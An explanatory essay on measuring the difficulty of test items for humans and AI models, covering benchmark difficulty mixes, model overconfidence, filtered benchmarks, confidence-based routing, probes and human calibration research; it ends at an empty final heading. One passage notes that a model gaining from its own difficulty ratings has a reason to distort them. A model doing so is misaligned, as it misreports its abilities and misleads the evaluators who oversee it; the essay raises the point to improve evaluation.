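# Measuring how hard a test item is, independently of the human or AI being tested

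## What does it mean for one test item to be hard?

An item is a single question, task or data point in a test, and item difficulty is a measure of how hard it is. The concept comes from educational and psychological testing, where examiners need to know which questions separate strong candidates from weak ones. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) also use it, because they compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with official answers. The solver is the person or AI system being tested. The judge assigns the difficulty and can be a teacher, a panel of experts, a statistical formula or the solver itself.

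*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) distinguishes two roles that the same language model can fill: an observer, which receives a question with its correct solution and estimates how hard students will find the question, and an actor, which has to answer it.

A dataset also has a difficulty, usually the average success rate over its items, but this average does not determine how hard any one item is. Suppose a class averages 70% on each of two ten-question quizzes. In the first quiz, 70% of the pupils answer each question correctly. In the second, all the pupils get the same seven questions right and the other three wrong. The quizzes are equally hard, but no question in the first has the same difficulty as any question in the second.

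### Four meanings of "hard"

People call an item hard for at least four reasons, and it can be hard in one of these ways but easy in the others.

An item may be hard because many solvers fail it. "What is the capital of Australia?" takes two seconds to answer and requires no reasoning, but plenty of people say Sydney. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measure difficulty in this sense as the share of a reference population that gets the item wrong:

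difficulty = (solvers who fail the item) / (solvers who attempt it).

The reference population is the set of people or models whose answers fix the scale, and the number depends on it. At a quiz night in Canberra, the same question would be one of the easiest of the evening. *DARE* (2026) uses the same ratio for AI agents that repair software, and notes that it describes difficulty for those agents rather than a property of the task that holds for any population. How much the choice of population matters is partly an empirical question. Bao and colleagues compared the failure rates of eight language models with human-derived difficulty labels on two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.354 on one set and 0.535 on the other, so the two orderings are related but not closely enough to safely substitute one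 for the other.

Second, an item may be hard because it takes a long time. Anyone who can add can total a year of grocery receipts, but doing so takes an evening.

An item may also demand a lot of one particular ability. Driving directions with nine turns, heard once, put a heavy load on memory and hardly any on reasoning. A demand level is a judge's rating of such a load on a fixed rubric. These demands seem to cause many failures. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose explanations of why more models fail on some questions than on others, then checked the explanations on new questions. Most of the explanations that held up concerned operations the solver must perform, such as putting at least five things in order, and few concerned surface features such as text length.

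Finally, the problem itself may be complex for any solver. A couple seating forty wedding guests so that no two feuding relatives share a table faces a vast number of possible arrangements, and so would a computer. One precise measure of this complexity is the minimum number of computational steps that a solution requires. This last meaning comes closest to intrinsic difficulty, which belongs to the item and does not depend on which solver is being tested. Researchers disagree about whether single items have intrinsic difficulty, and they sometimes use the word "intrinsic" loosely. Bao and colleagues describe difficulty as "the intrinsic property of the item relative to a solver population", which is close to a contradiction under the ordinary meaning of "intrinsic".

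### Objective and perceived difficulty

A different division cuts across these four. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, distinguish objective difficulty, which can be measured from the task itself (for instance by counting its features), from perceived difficulty, which is difficulty for a particular human or AI. Confidence, the probability that a particular decision is correct, is the usual proxy for perceived difficulty on single items. The paper distinguishes confidence from uncertainty, the spread of probability over all possible outcomes. A doctor who gives influenza a 60% chance has the same confidence whether the other 40% falls on one rival diagnosis or is spread over eight, but her uncertainty is greater with eight.

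To show that confidence and performance can diverge, Spitzer and colleagues took ten random pictures from a public dataset in which people had named the object and reported low, medium or high confidence. They fine-tuned an image-recognition network on the dataset and estimated its confidence by running it repeatedly with random parts disabled. Three of the pictures had the same success rate but very different confidence. On two of them, the network's confidence was low while people's was medium to high. People also differed from one another on almost every picture. The ten pictures are only an illustration; Spitzer and colleagues propose the full experiment in the paper but do not report results from it.

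The proposal does point out that any comparison of people with machines has to account for whether each knows how common the answers are. An AI model usually learns this from training data of the same kind as the test, but people normally aren't told. If nine pictures in ten show cats, a solver who knows this has an easier task than one who does not, even though both look at the same picture. Spitzer and colleagues therefore plan to tell some of their participants how common each answer is.

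Their category of perceived difficulty is rather wide, though, because it includes two different kinds of evidence, average success rates and confidence. A success rate measures what solvers did, while confidence is a solver's estimate of how well it will do or has done. Self-assessed difficulty is narrower and covers only ratings that come from the solver's own report or confidence. Success rates and confidence agree only to the extent that the solver is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual success rate.

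### How the mix of items changes a score

Difficulty matters for a score because a score is an average over whatever items the test happens to contain. Take two models. Model A solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones; model B solves 85% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. On a test with 80% easy items, A scores 82% and B scores 78%. On a test with equal numbers of each, A scores 62.5% and B scores 67.5%. The models have swapped rank and neither of them has changed. (The two draw level when two thirds of the items are easy.)

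Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on how far this effect can go. They place every item at a point z between 0, the easiest, and 1, the hardest, and write Δ(z) for the gap between two models' expected success rates at difficulty z. The score gap on a benchmark is the plain average of Δ over its items. The gap that the user of the benchmark actually cares about is the average of Δ over some target distribution of difficulties, which may look quite different. Let W₁ be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, i.e. the average distance by which one would have to shift items along the axis to turn the benchmark's mix into the target mix. Let L be a ceiling on how fast Δ changes along the axis. Then

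|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target| ≤ L × W₁.

Shifting an item by a distance d changes Δ at that item by at most L × d, and averaging over all the shifts gives the bound. So if the gap under the target is larger than L × W₁, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

Suppose the easy items in the example above are at 0.25 and the hard ones at 0.75, and B's lead over A rises in a straight line from −10 points to +20. The lead rises 30 points over half the axis, so L is 60 points. Changing the 80/20 mix to an even one shifts 30% of the items by 0.5, so W₁ is 0.15 and the bound is 9 points. The actual change, from A ahead by 4 to B ahead by 5, is also 9 points. L depends on which two models are compared, while W₁ depends on the benchmark's mix of items. If the gap between two models is the same at every difficulty, L is zero and changing the mix doesn't change the gap.

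Sun and colleagues then measured W₁ for 25 popular benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. They estimated item difficulties with item response theory (IRT), which uses statistical models to infer solvers' abilities and items' difficulties together from a table of answers. Their target was a uniform spread, with items at even intervals from easiest to hardest. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from this target, a tenth of the whole range. The distances ranged from 0.036 to 0.178, with the school-science benchmark ScienceQA the furthest from the target. Statistical error in the difficulty estimates typically makes a distance uncertain by about 0.011, so the distances are fairly reliable. The count of ten is sensitive to the cutoff, however, because a set of logic puzzles just misses it at 0.099.

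A large distance shows only that a ranking could be wrong. Sun and colleagues tested for actual errors more directly. They removed items from the crowded difficulty ranges of eight mathematics benchmarks, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, whereas removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three benchmarks did not change. The mix of difficulties can evidently distort a ranking badly, but it had little effect on most of these benchmarks.

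Gaps in the spread of item difficulty cause a separate problem for anyone who uses a benchmark to track a model's progress in training. Sun and colleagues found a gap at least a tenth as wide as the full difficulty range in eight of the 25 benchmarks. They prove that an improvement limited to a stretch of difficulty no wider than the largest gap may not show up in the results, however often one repeats the test.

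Sun and colleagues justify the uniform target as follows. Suppose we know the average gap between two models along the difficulty axis but not where on the axis the gap lies. Uniform weights are then the only ones that guarantee a score gap at least as large as that average. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the uniform target suits every purpose, and it clearly does not, since a test for a job that consists mostly of routine cases should contain mostly routine cases.

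The argument also assumes that the units of difficulty are meaningful, because an average "along the axis" gives equal weight to equal lengths of the axis. Stretching the upper half of the scale makes a uniform benchmark non-uniform, even though the items and their order haven't changed. Sun and colleagues rescale difficulty within each benchmark, so that its easiest item sits at 0 and its hardest at 1. A set of primary-school sums and a set of olympiad problems could therefore both count as perfectly uniform, and a single exceptionally hard item can squeeze all the others towards 0.

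### Other uses, and five requirements

A measure of difficulty has uses beyond scoring. Any fair comparison of people with AI needs one. It would also help decide which items people should check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of a fact-checking system from 87.7% to 89.3% by passing its low-confidence items to human raters. However, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that the routing rules they tried added little on average. A measure of difficulty also helps in choosing training data, since some methods of teaching both people and machines present examples in order of difficulty.

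For all these purposes a good measure would have to meet five requirements.

1. It does not rest on the solver's own report or answers. Otherwise a model that fails an item thereby makes the item harder, and its failure starts to excuse itself. Bao and colleagues take this precaution when they study a single model: they compute difficulty from the failures of the other models only.

2. It means the same for humans and AI. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave small puzzles to 521 people and three AI models. They took response time as the sign of difficulty for people and, for the models, the number of reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working towards an answer. Arithmetic puzzles were relatively the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model. Within one kind of puzzle,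 people and models largely agreed on which were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72, but over all 100 puzzles in the main study the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Some of this reversal may come from the yardsticks, since seconds and tokens are not the same quantity. A related complication has a name in psychometrics, the study of mental measurement: differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability.

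3. It covers items that nobody has solved. The failure rate of every such item is 100%, so a famous open problem in mathematics gets the same figure as an exam question slightly beyond the class that sat it.

4. It separates missing information from computational difficulty. Information is missing when the item and the solver's permitted sources do not determine the answer, as when somebody asks which card lies on top of a shuffled deck. The difficulty is computational when the available information does determine the answer but finding it takes many steps, as with the prime factors of a very long number. A roomful of people may fail at both, and only the second would give way to more work.

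5. Label errors do not distort it. A label error is a wrong official answer or a faulty grader, and it makes an item look hard because solvers who are right count as wrong. Among the explanations that Cui and colleagues tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a flawed official answer applied to only about 1% of the held-out items but had the largest effect of their top five. Those items came out 3.7 units harder than the rest on the IRT scale, against 1.5 units for problems that need several dependent steps of calculation. A difference of 3.7 units takes a model from an even chance of success to about one in forty. The estimate rests on a handful of items, but its direction is no surprise: on a question with a wrong answer key, the better solvers are the ones who lose the mark.

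## Why should a model not rate the difficulty of its own test?

If an evaluator sorts test items by the tested model's own estimates of how likely it is to succeed, then reports its accuracy on the easy and hard items separately, the results describe the model's confidence more than its ability, even though they look informative. These estimates are easy to collect because the model reads every item anyway.

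### A worked example

Suppose two models take the same 100-item test, and each rates every item easy or hard before answering it.

| | Items it rated easy | Items it rated hard | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76 of 90 right (84%) | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 78 right |
| Model B | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 59 right |

B is ahead in both groups, yet A has 19 more right answers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the models sorted the items differently, and A rated at least 70 items easy that B rated hard. The 84% and the 95% are therefore scores on different sets of questions, so comparing them makes little sense.

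A could also overtake B without changing any of its answers. Suppose A rates difficulty more cautiously and moves 50 items from easy to hard, including 37 that it gets right. It now has 39 of 40 right in its easy group (97.5%) and 39 of 60 right in its hard group (65%). A leads B in both groups, but its total is still 78 right answers.

If an outside judge decides which items are easy and which are hard, each model's total is an average of its scores on the easy and hard items, with the same weights for both models. A model that leads in both groups must therefore lead overall.

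A model's accuracy on the items it gives itself an 80% chance of solving measures its calibration. A perfectly calibrated model scores 80% on them whether it is strong or weak. A model with perfect foresight would rate every item it was going to solve as easy and every other item as hard. It would then score 100% on the easy items and 0% on the hard ones, whether it solved 10 items or 90. Better self-knowledge doesn't fix this problem, because it makes accuracy within each difficulty group depend less on the model's ability.

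A model that gains from its ratings also has a reason to distort them.

### How well models predict their own success

The evidence is that models do not know their own abilities well, though the objection would stand even if they did. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on predictions that models make before or during a task. Earlier studies of advance predictions, going back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), had covered only single-step tasks.

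Such predictions can go wrong in two ways. A model may be overconfident, so that its predicted success rate exceeds its true one, or it may fail to tell the tasks it can do from those it can't. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination. Its usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the worked example, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.65, so they sort their own items about equally well even though they are 19 answers apart.

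In the first experiment, models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise work out the solution before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models did not generally do better on either measure, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and appeared to distinguish the tasks better.

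In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each offer. It earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every offer would earn nothing, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Although the models could see the results of their earlier jobs, every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%.

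Some models did learn to decline more offers. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half, and its profits rose, whereas GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. But Sonnet had become more cautious without getting better at discriminating between tasks it could and couldn't do, much like model A when it moved 50 items from easy to hard. Given the probabilities they stated, the models accepted and declined offers roughly as a rational decision-maker would. This is some evidence that the stated probabilities guide the models' behaviour and that the problem is in the estimates themselves.

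Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks that involve repairing real software. Each model could issue up to 70 commands per task and gave a new estimate after every one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as a model got to know the task. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. A model's rating of a task's difficulty therefore depends on when the model gives it, as well as on which model is asked.

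These models date from 2024 and 2025, but overconfidence has persisted. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, and two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model estimated its probability of success from the task description alone, and Suvarna and colleagues compared this estimate with its actual success rate over repeated attempts. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, they overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points, respectively. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

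Models overestimate themselves by widely different amounts, and the amount also varies between items, so an evaluator cannot correct their ratings by subtracting a fixed number. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so a scale built on their own ratings would show the task as equally easy for both. Qwen3.5-9B's prediction was closer on another task, where it gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but afterwards it judged 31 of those attempts to be successes.

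The Brier score reflects both overconfidence and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier benchmark and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models would have scored better by answering "50%" every time, which never scores worse than 0.25. Asking for a difficulty rating instead of a probability doesn't seem to help, since *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports that models' ratings barely predict their own errors.

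### Tests made of items that models fail

A model's results can distort a difficulty scale even if the model never rates the questions. Test-makers who want a hard benchmark often test candidate questions on existing models and keep those that the models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes such a filter. Nearly 1,000 academics and other experts contributed questions, and each question first went to several leading models. A question passed if the models answered it incorrectly or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. Over 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, which human reviewers then reduced to a final set of 2,500.

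Filtering out questions that models already answer correctly is useful, because a test on which every model scores above 90% can't distinguish the best ones. But it makes "hard" mean "hard for the models that did the filtering". Suppose two equally able models each solve half of 1,000 questions, with no connection between which ones they solve, and a test-maker keeps the 500 that the first model failed. On this test, the first model will score close to zero and the second about 50%.

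Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at release, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, are "partially by design". They attribute the scores above zero to chance variation in the models' answers, and warn against reading much into small changes near the bottom of the scale. They still present the results as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts, and they understate the effect of the filter. It removed questions that models could answer but not those that people could answer, so it would produce a gap even if models and experts were equally able.

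Including models that took no part in the filtering doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models tend to fail the same items. Shi and colleagues compared errors on safety-related tasks and found a correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between a model and a panel of people. Selecting items that one model fails will therefore usually lower other models' scores more than people's.

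The same selection also makes models look more overconfident than they are. A perfectly calibrated model might give itself an 80% chance on each of 1,000 questions and get 800 right. If the test-maker discards those 800, the model is still 80% confident on each of the remaining 200 but gets them all wrong. Phan and colleagues report calibration errors of 73% to 89% on the finished exam. Given the experiments above, much of that may be real overconfidence, but some of it must come from how they chose the questions.

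This kind of filter also concentrates label errors. Suppose two of 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key. If models solve 78 of the 98 sound questions, the filter passes the other 20 and both faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 2% to 9%. Human review should catch some of these, but it evidently missed many in Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. The 99 were text-only questions that require several steps of reasoning, so the proportion may differ in the rest of the exam.

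Some benchmarks use a single model to grade the difficulty of their existing items. The easier benchmark in the terminal-task experiments divides its 100 tasks into four levels, from easy to extremely hard, based on Claude Haiku 4.5. These levels may be a reasonable guide for testing other models. But if someone used them to analyse Claude Haiku 4.5 itself, its scores would fall from one level to the next largely because of how the levels were defined.

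### Where a model's confidence is useful

Self-assessment does have a good use, which is deciding which items a person should check. The fact-checking system of Jain and colleagues judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its verdict was the majority one, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. Jain and colleagues accepted the verdict wherever confidence exceeded 0.62 and gave the other 280 sentences to people, who each worked without seeing the system's output. This raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, about 30 more sentences right. (They picked 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, which flatters the result a little, although every threshold in a fairly wide range gave some gain.)

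On the 280 sentences where the system's answers conflicted, the system scored 60.5% and the people 71.3%. Over all 1,918 sentences, the system scored 87.7% and the people's majority vote 80.6%. Nobody told the people that the system's confidence was low on the 280 sentences, yet they also did worse on them. The system's confidence must therefore reflect something about the sentences, not only about the system.

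The figures imply that on the remaining 1,638 sentences, where the system was confident, it scored about 92% and people scored about 82%. On the sentences where it was unsure, the system's accuracy was 32 points lower and people's was 11 points lower. The confidence score therefore mostly reflected difficulty specific to the system, which is why routing the unsure sentences to people worked. If people's accuracy had fallen as far as the system's, handing them those sentences would have reduced overall accuracy.

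The shared part of the drop may not come from intrinsic difficulty either. Some sentences may have had no decisive evidence online, and others may have had doubtful official labels, since human raters assigned those labels too. Either problem would lower both scores, and the experiment can't distinguish these sentences from ones that were simply difficult to check.

Later work suggests that the gain depends heavily on the material. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items, ranging from expert science questions to spotting deception, and averaged GPT-5-mini's self-reported confidence over repeated answers. On the 952 items used to test the routing, the model alone scored 68.9%, people scored 49.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%. Xu and colleagues point out that a study of this size cannot distinguish a 0.4-point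 gain from chance.

Here too, people did much worse on the model's low-confidence items, scoring 28.4% on a test set of 122, about 21 points below their overall score. Perhaps four of those points arise because Xu and colleagues drew more heavily on a collection of reasoning puzzles that people found hard throughout. The model still outscored people on these items, with 37.7%, so deferring to them would have gained little. However, the participants were not specialists, and experts might well have done better on the science questions.

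People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so there was room for improvement. The model's confidence did not indicate which items these were. On the three sets of deception items, its discrimination was about 0.50, no better than chance.

Shi and colleagues had more to gain from choosing the right source for each item. Across their 3,957 items, Sonnet scored 65.3% and panels of people scored 62.5%, but someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, at 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. But even when Shi and colleagues picked the best-performing rule for each of 260 combinations of data and method, the average result was 0.3 points below using the better of the two sources alone. Rescaling the confidence scores to match actual success rates improved calibration overall,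 but did not reliably make it easier to tell which answers were wrong.

### Difficulty in a model's internal activations

A model may contain information about difficulty that does not appear in its written output. As a language model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that researchers fit so that the sum predicts a label. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to 60 models, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. They then compared the probes' predictions with known difficulties on questions not used in the fitting.

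The highest rank correlation a probe reached was 0.88 for problems from American mathematics competitions and 0.81 for programming problems, with difficulty estimated from human results in both cases. It was 0.58 for the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, whose difficulty labels came from the success rates of language models.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But the two kinds of label belong to different questions, which confounds the comparison. Grade-school problems presumably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, and a narrower range lowers a correlation regardless of where the labels come from.

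They also tracked one small model during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probe for human difficulty remained stable or improved, while the probe for model-derived difficulty lost up to half its accuracy in the network's early and middle layers. This is consistent with the concern that difficulty ratings based on models' results become outdated as models improve, though the mismatch between the two sets of questions affects this finding too.

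A correlation of 0.88 is high, but the probe learned its difficulty scale from people's results and reproduced it for similar questions. That scale may also have little to do with how well the model itself would do. A model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) reached 0.82 on the competition problems, close to the figure for models more than a hundred times its size. This suggests that the probes mostly pick up features of the question, such as its topic or level. If so, they are more useful for estimating difficulty for people than for predicting where a given model will fail. When Shi and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether a model's finished answers were correct, the probes did not consistently improve decisions about which items to send to that model and which to people.

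*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a linear probe can recover the difficulty of mathematics problems, and proposed using language models as automatic difficulty annotators to save the cost of human labels. This avoids the circularity as long as one model labels the items and a different one takes the test. If evaluators instead read difficulty from each tested model's activations, each model again has its own scale. Even one model's scale may change. When Lugoloobi and Russell shifted a small model's activations towards the "easy" end of the probe's scale, the model wrote shorter answers to the same questions and solved more of them.

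### Allocating work and keeping score

The more a model's confidence score reflects its particular weaknesses, the more useful it is for deciding which items to hand to another solver, and the less useful it is for scoring a test. Handing over an item helps when it is hard for this model and easier for whoever takes over, but not when it is equally hard for everyone. A difficulty measure used to compare solvers has to leave out whatever is peculiar to the solver being measured.

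Mistakes are also easier to notice when a model's confidence is used to decide which items go to people than when it is used to label difficulty. If the wrong items go to people, the combined accuracy falls, and anyone with the right answers can see it, as Shi and colleagues did. But any division into easy and hard items yields two plausible-looking scores, and an evaluator can't tell from the scores that the division was poor. An evaluator interested in self-knowledge can report calibration and discrimination as separate results, next to a score on items whose difficulty somebody else has set.

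## Why should people not rate the difficulty of their own test?

Sorting test items by the test-taker's own confidence is circular, whether the test-taker is a person or a model. Most difficulty labels, however, come from people who write the test or know its subject well. They avoid the circularity because nobody is scoring them, but they have to estimate how other people will do.

### Test-takers and the hard-easy effect

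Psychologists usually study confidence with questions that have two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. A participant picks an answer and states the probability that it is right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). In the typical results that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarise, participants were right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, about 75% when they said 90%, and about 80% when they said 100%.

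The size of the error depends on the difficulty of the questions. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes two nearly impossible tasks: telling whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, and predicting from a chart whether a stock would rise or fall. Participants scored 53% and 47%, about chance, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, 50 psychology graduate students did better, but the least knowledgeable were substantially overconfident on the hardest items and the most knowledgeable were substantially underconfident on the easiest. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, also appeared when one group took a test of 50 hard items and another a test of 50 easy ones, so it doesn't depend on mixing the two kinds in one test.

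Across 16 such experiments, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.91, so average confidence ranks whole tests well. But it ranged only from 65% to 86%, while accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, so it makes hard tests look easier than they are.

Those averages cover many people and many items, and confidence is a poorer guide to a single item. Among the ten pictures that Spitzer and colleagues examined, three had equal success rates but very different confidence. The pictures come from ImageNet-16H, the only one of the three public datasets they considered that recorded each person's own confidence. The researchers converted the three possible confidence ratings to 0, 0.5 and 1. This assumes that the two steps are equal, and such a coarse scale may exaggerate some differences and hide others.

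Misjudging difficulty matters when people decide which items to hand to an AI. Spitzer and colleagues report that Fügener and colleagues compared ways of dividing items between people and an AI, and found that people misjudged how difficult the items were. Someone who misjudges difficulty will keep some items that she gets wrong and hand over others that she would have got right.

Lichtenstein and colleagues tested whether experts are better calibrated in their own field, since they may have thought about its limits. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students were no better calibrated on psychology, and they got 76% right on both sets.

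### How much of the effect is statistical?

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that most of the hard-easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it. They start from a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more right. But people who picked their confidence at random between 50% and 100% would average 75% confidence on every test, so they would switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at the same point. Real participants don't answer at random, but any noise in their confidence ratings pushes the results toward the same pattern, because errors at either end of the scale can only go toward the middle.

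Luck in the score has a similar effect. Suppose someone has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 75% confidence. If she scores 80% on one short quiz and 70% on another, she looks five points underconfident on the first and five points overconfident on the second, even though her stated confidence matches her true chance on both.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed the studies that used two-answer general-knowledge questions. After they corrected for both problems, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. They also found that overconfidence depends on how the experimenter chose the questions, even when difficulty is equal. Lichtenstein and colleagues call some questions deceptive, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. These questions make people look overconfident because they lead many people to the same wrong answer. The filter for Humanity's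 Last Exam, which kept questions that models got wrong, inflates models' apparent overconfidence for much the same reason.

*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) works out the mathematical conditions under which the effect appears and concludes that all types of judges almost always show it. Researchers can therefore infer little from it about how people think.

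This critique argues convincingly against a special bias in human reasoning, but it only partly supports using confidence to measure difficulty. Although luck affects measured accuracy less as people answer more questions, every rating still contains noise from how people state their confidence. This noise compresses a difficulty scale even when people's underlying judgment is unbiased.

In 1999, Kruger and Dunning proposed that people with little skill in a field also lack the knowledge to notice it, so low scorers overestimate themselves most. Critics answer that much of this pattern is regression to the mean, because if people know their own level only imperfectly, low scorers will on average guess too high and high scorers too low. For example, if nobody had any idea how good they were, everyone might guess that they were at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average rank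 is the 12.5th percentile, would then overestimate by an average of 47.5 points, and the top quarter would underestimate by 27.5. The low scorers would look much worse at judging themselves, even though the high scorers knew just as little about their own level.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for evidence of the effect that regression to the mean would not produce. They asked 929 people to rate their own intelligence and gave them a standard reasoning test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. If low scorers had less insight into their ability, their self-ratings should have scattered more widely around the general trend, and the trend should have curved. They found no significant difference in scatter and an essentially straight line. They concluded that the effect may be real for some skills but much smaller than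 earlier studies had reported.

Hiller (2023) points out in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that their result depends on how they turned the self-ratings into numbers. Participants marked one of 25 boxes, and the researchers converted the boxes to IQ scores in equal steps from 40 to 160. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred reaches. Someone who marks box 20 more likely means that she is smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. On this reading, the conversion exaggerated the errors of high scorers and reduced those of low scorers, so it could have hidden a real difference. Hiller did not reanalyse the data, and he concedes that he is assuming what participants meant by the boxes.

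The question is still open, but the case against self-rated difficulty doesn't depend on the answer. Both accounts predict that weak solvers will tend to overrate their chances and strong solvers to underrate theirs. A scale made from such ratings would understate the gap in ability that a test is supposed to measure.

### Authors and experts

An expert may misjudge an item because she no longer finds it difficult. A mathematician might expect beginners to find "3x + 5 = 20" easier than a story about buying three equally priced tickets and a £5 programme for £20 in total, because the equation is shorter and has no words to interpret. But a child who has never seen algebra may solve the story by subtracting five and dividing the rest by three, and not know what to do with the x. Education researchers call this the expert blind spot, in which experts use the structure of their subject to judge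 what learners will find hard. Nathan and Petrosino (2003) studied it in trainee teachers.

Examiners nevertheless rely on experts' estimates when they set pass marks. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes one of the most widely used procedures, the Angoff method. Each subject expert on a panel estimates the percentage of borderline candidates who would answer each item correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates across all experts and items.

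Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on each item of a 50-item science test. The teachers predicted the results of the whole group more accurately than those of the borderline pupils, but neither set of predictions was very accurate. This was despite the teachers knowing the pupils, whereas an exam panel normally has to imagine its borderline candidates.

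People often assign difficulty levels to the problems in AI benchmarks. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, uses levels from 1 to 5. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) compared these levels with difficulties estimated from the answers of 140 language models. The median difficulty generally rose with the level, so the labels help predict the difficulty of groups of problems. But difficulties varied more at the higher levels, which makes a high label a weaker guide to any one problem. The medians departed from this order at level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra.

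Qu and colleagues think these exceptions probably reflect a difference between what people judge hard and what is hard for models. That is plausible, given the modest correlations Bao and colleagues found between human labels and models' failure rates. But no people answered the problems in this comparison, so it can't show whether the labels are wrong for people. Some hard problems may also look easy because they were in the models' training data, a possibility Qu and colleagues raise for benchmarks in general.

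### Do comparisons by outside judges work better?

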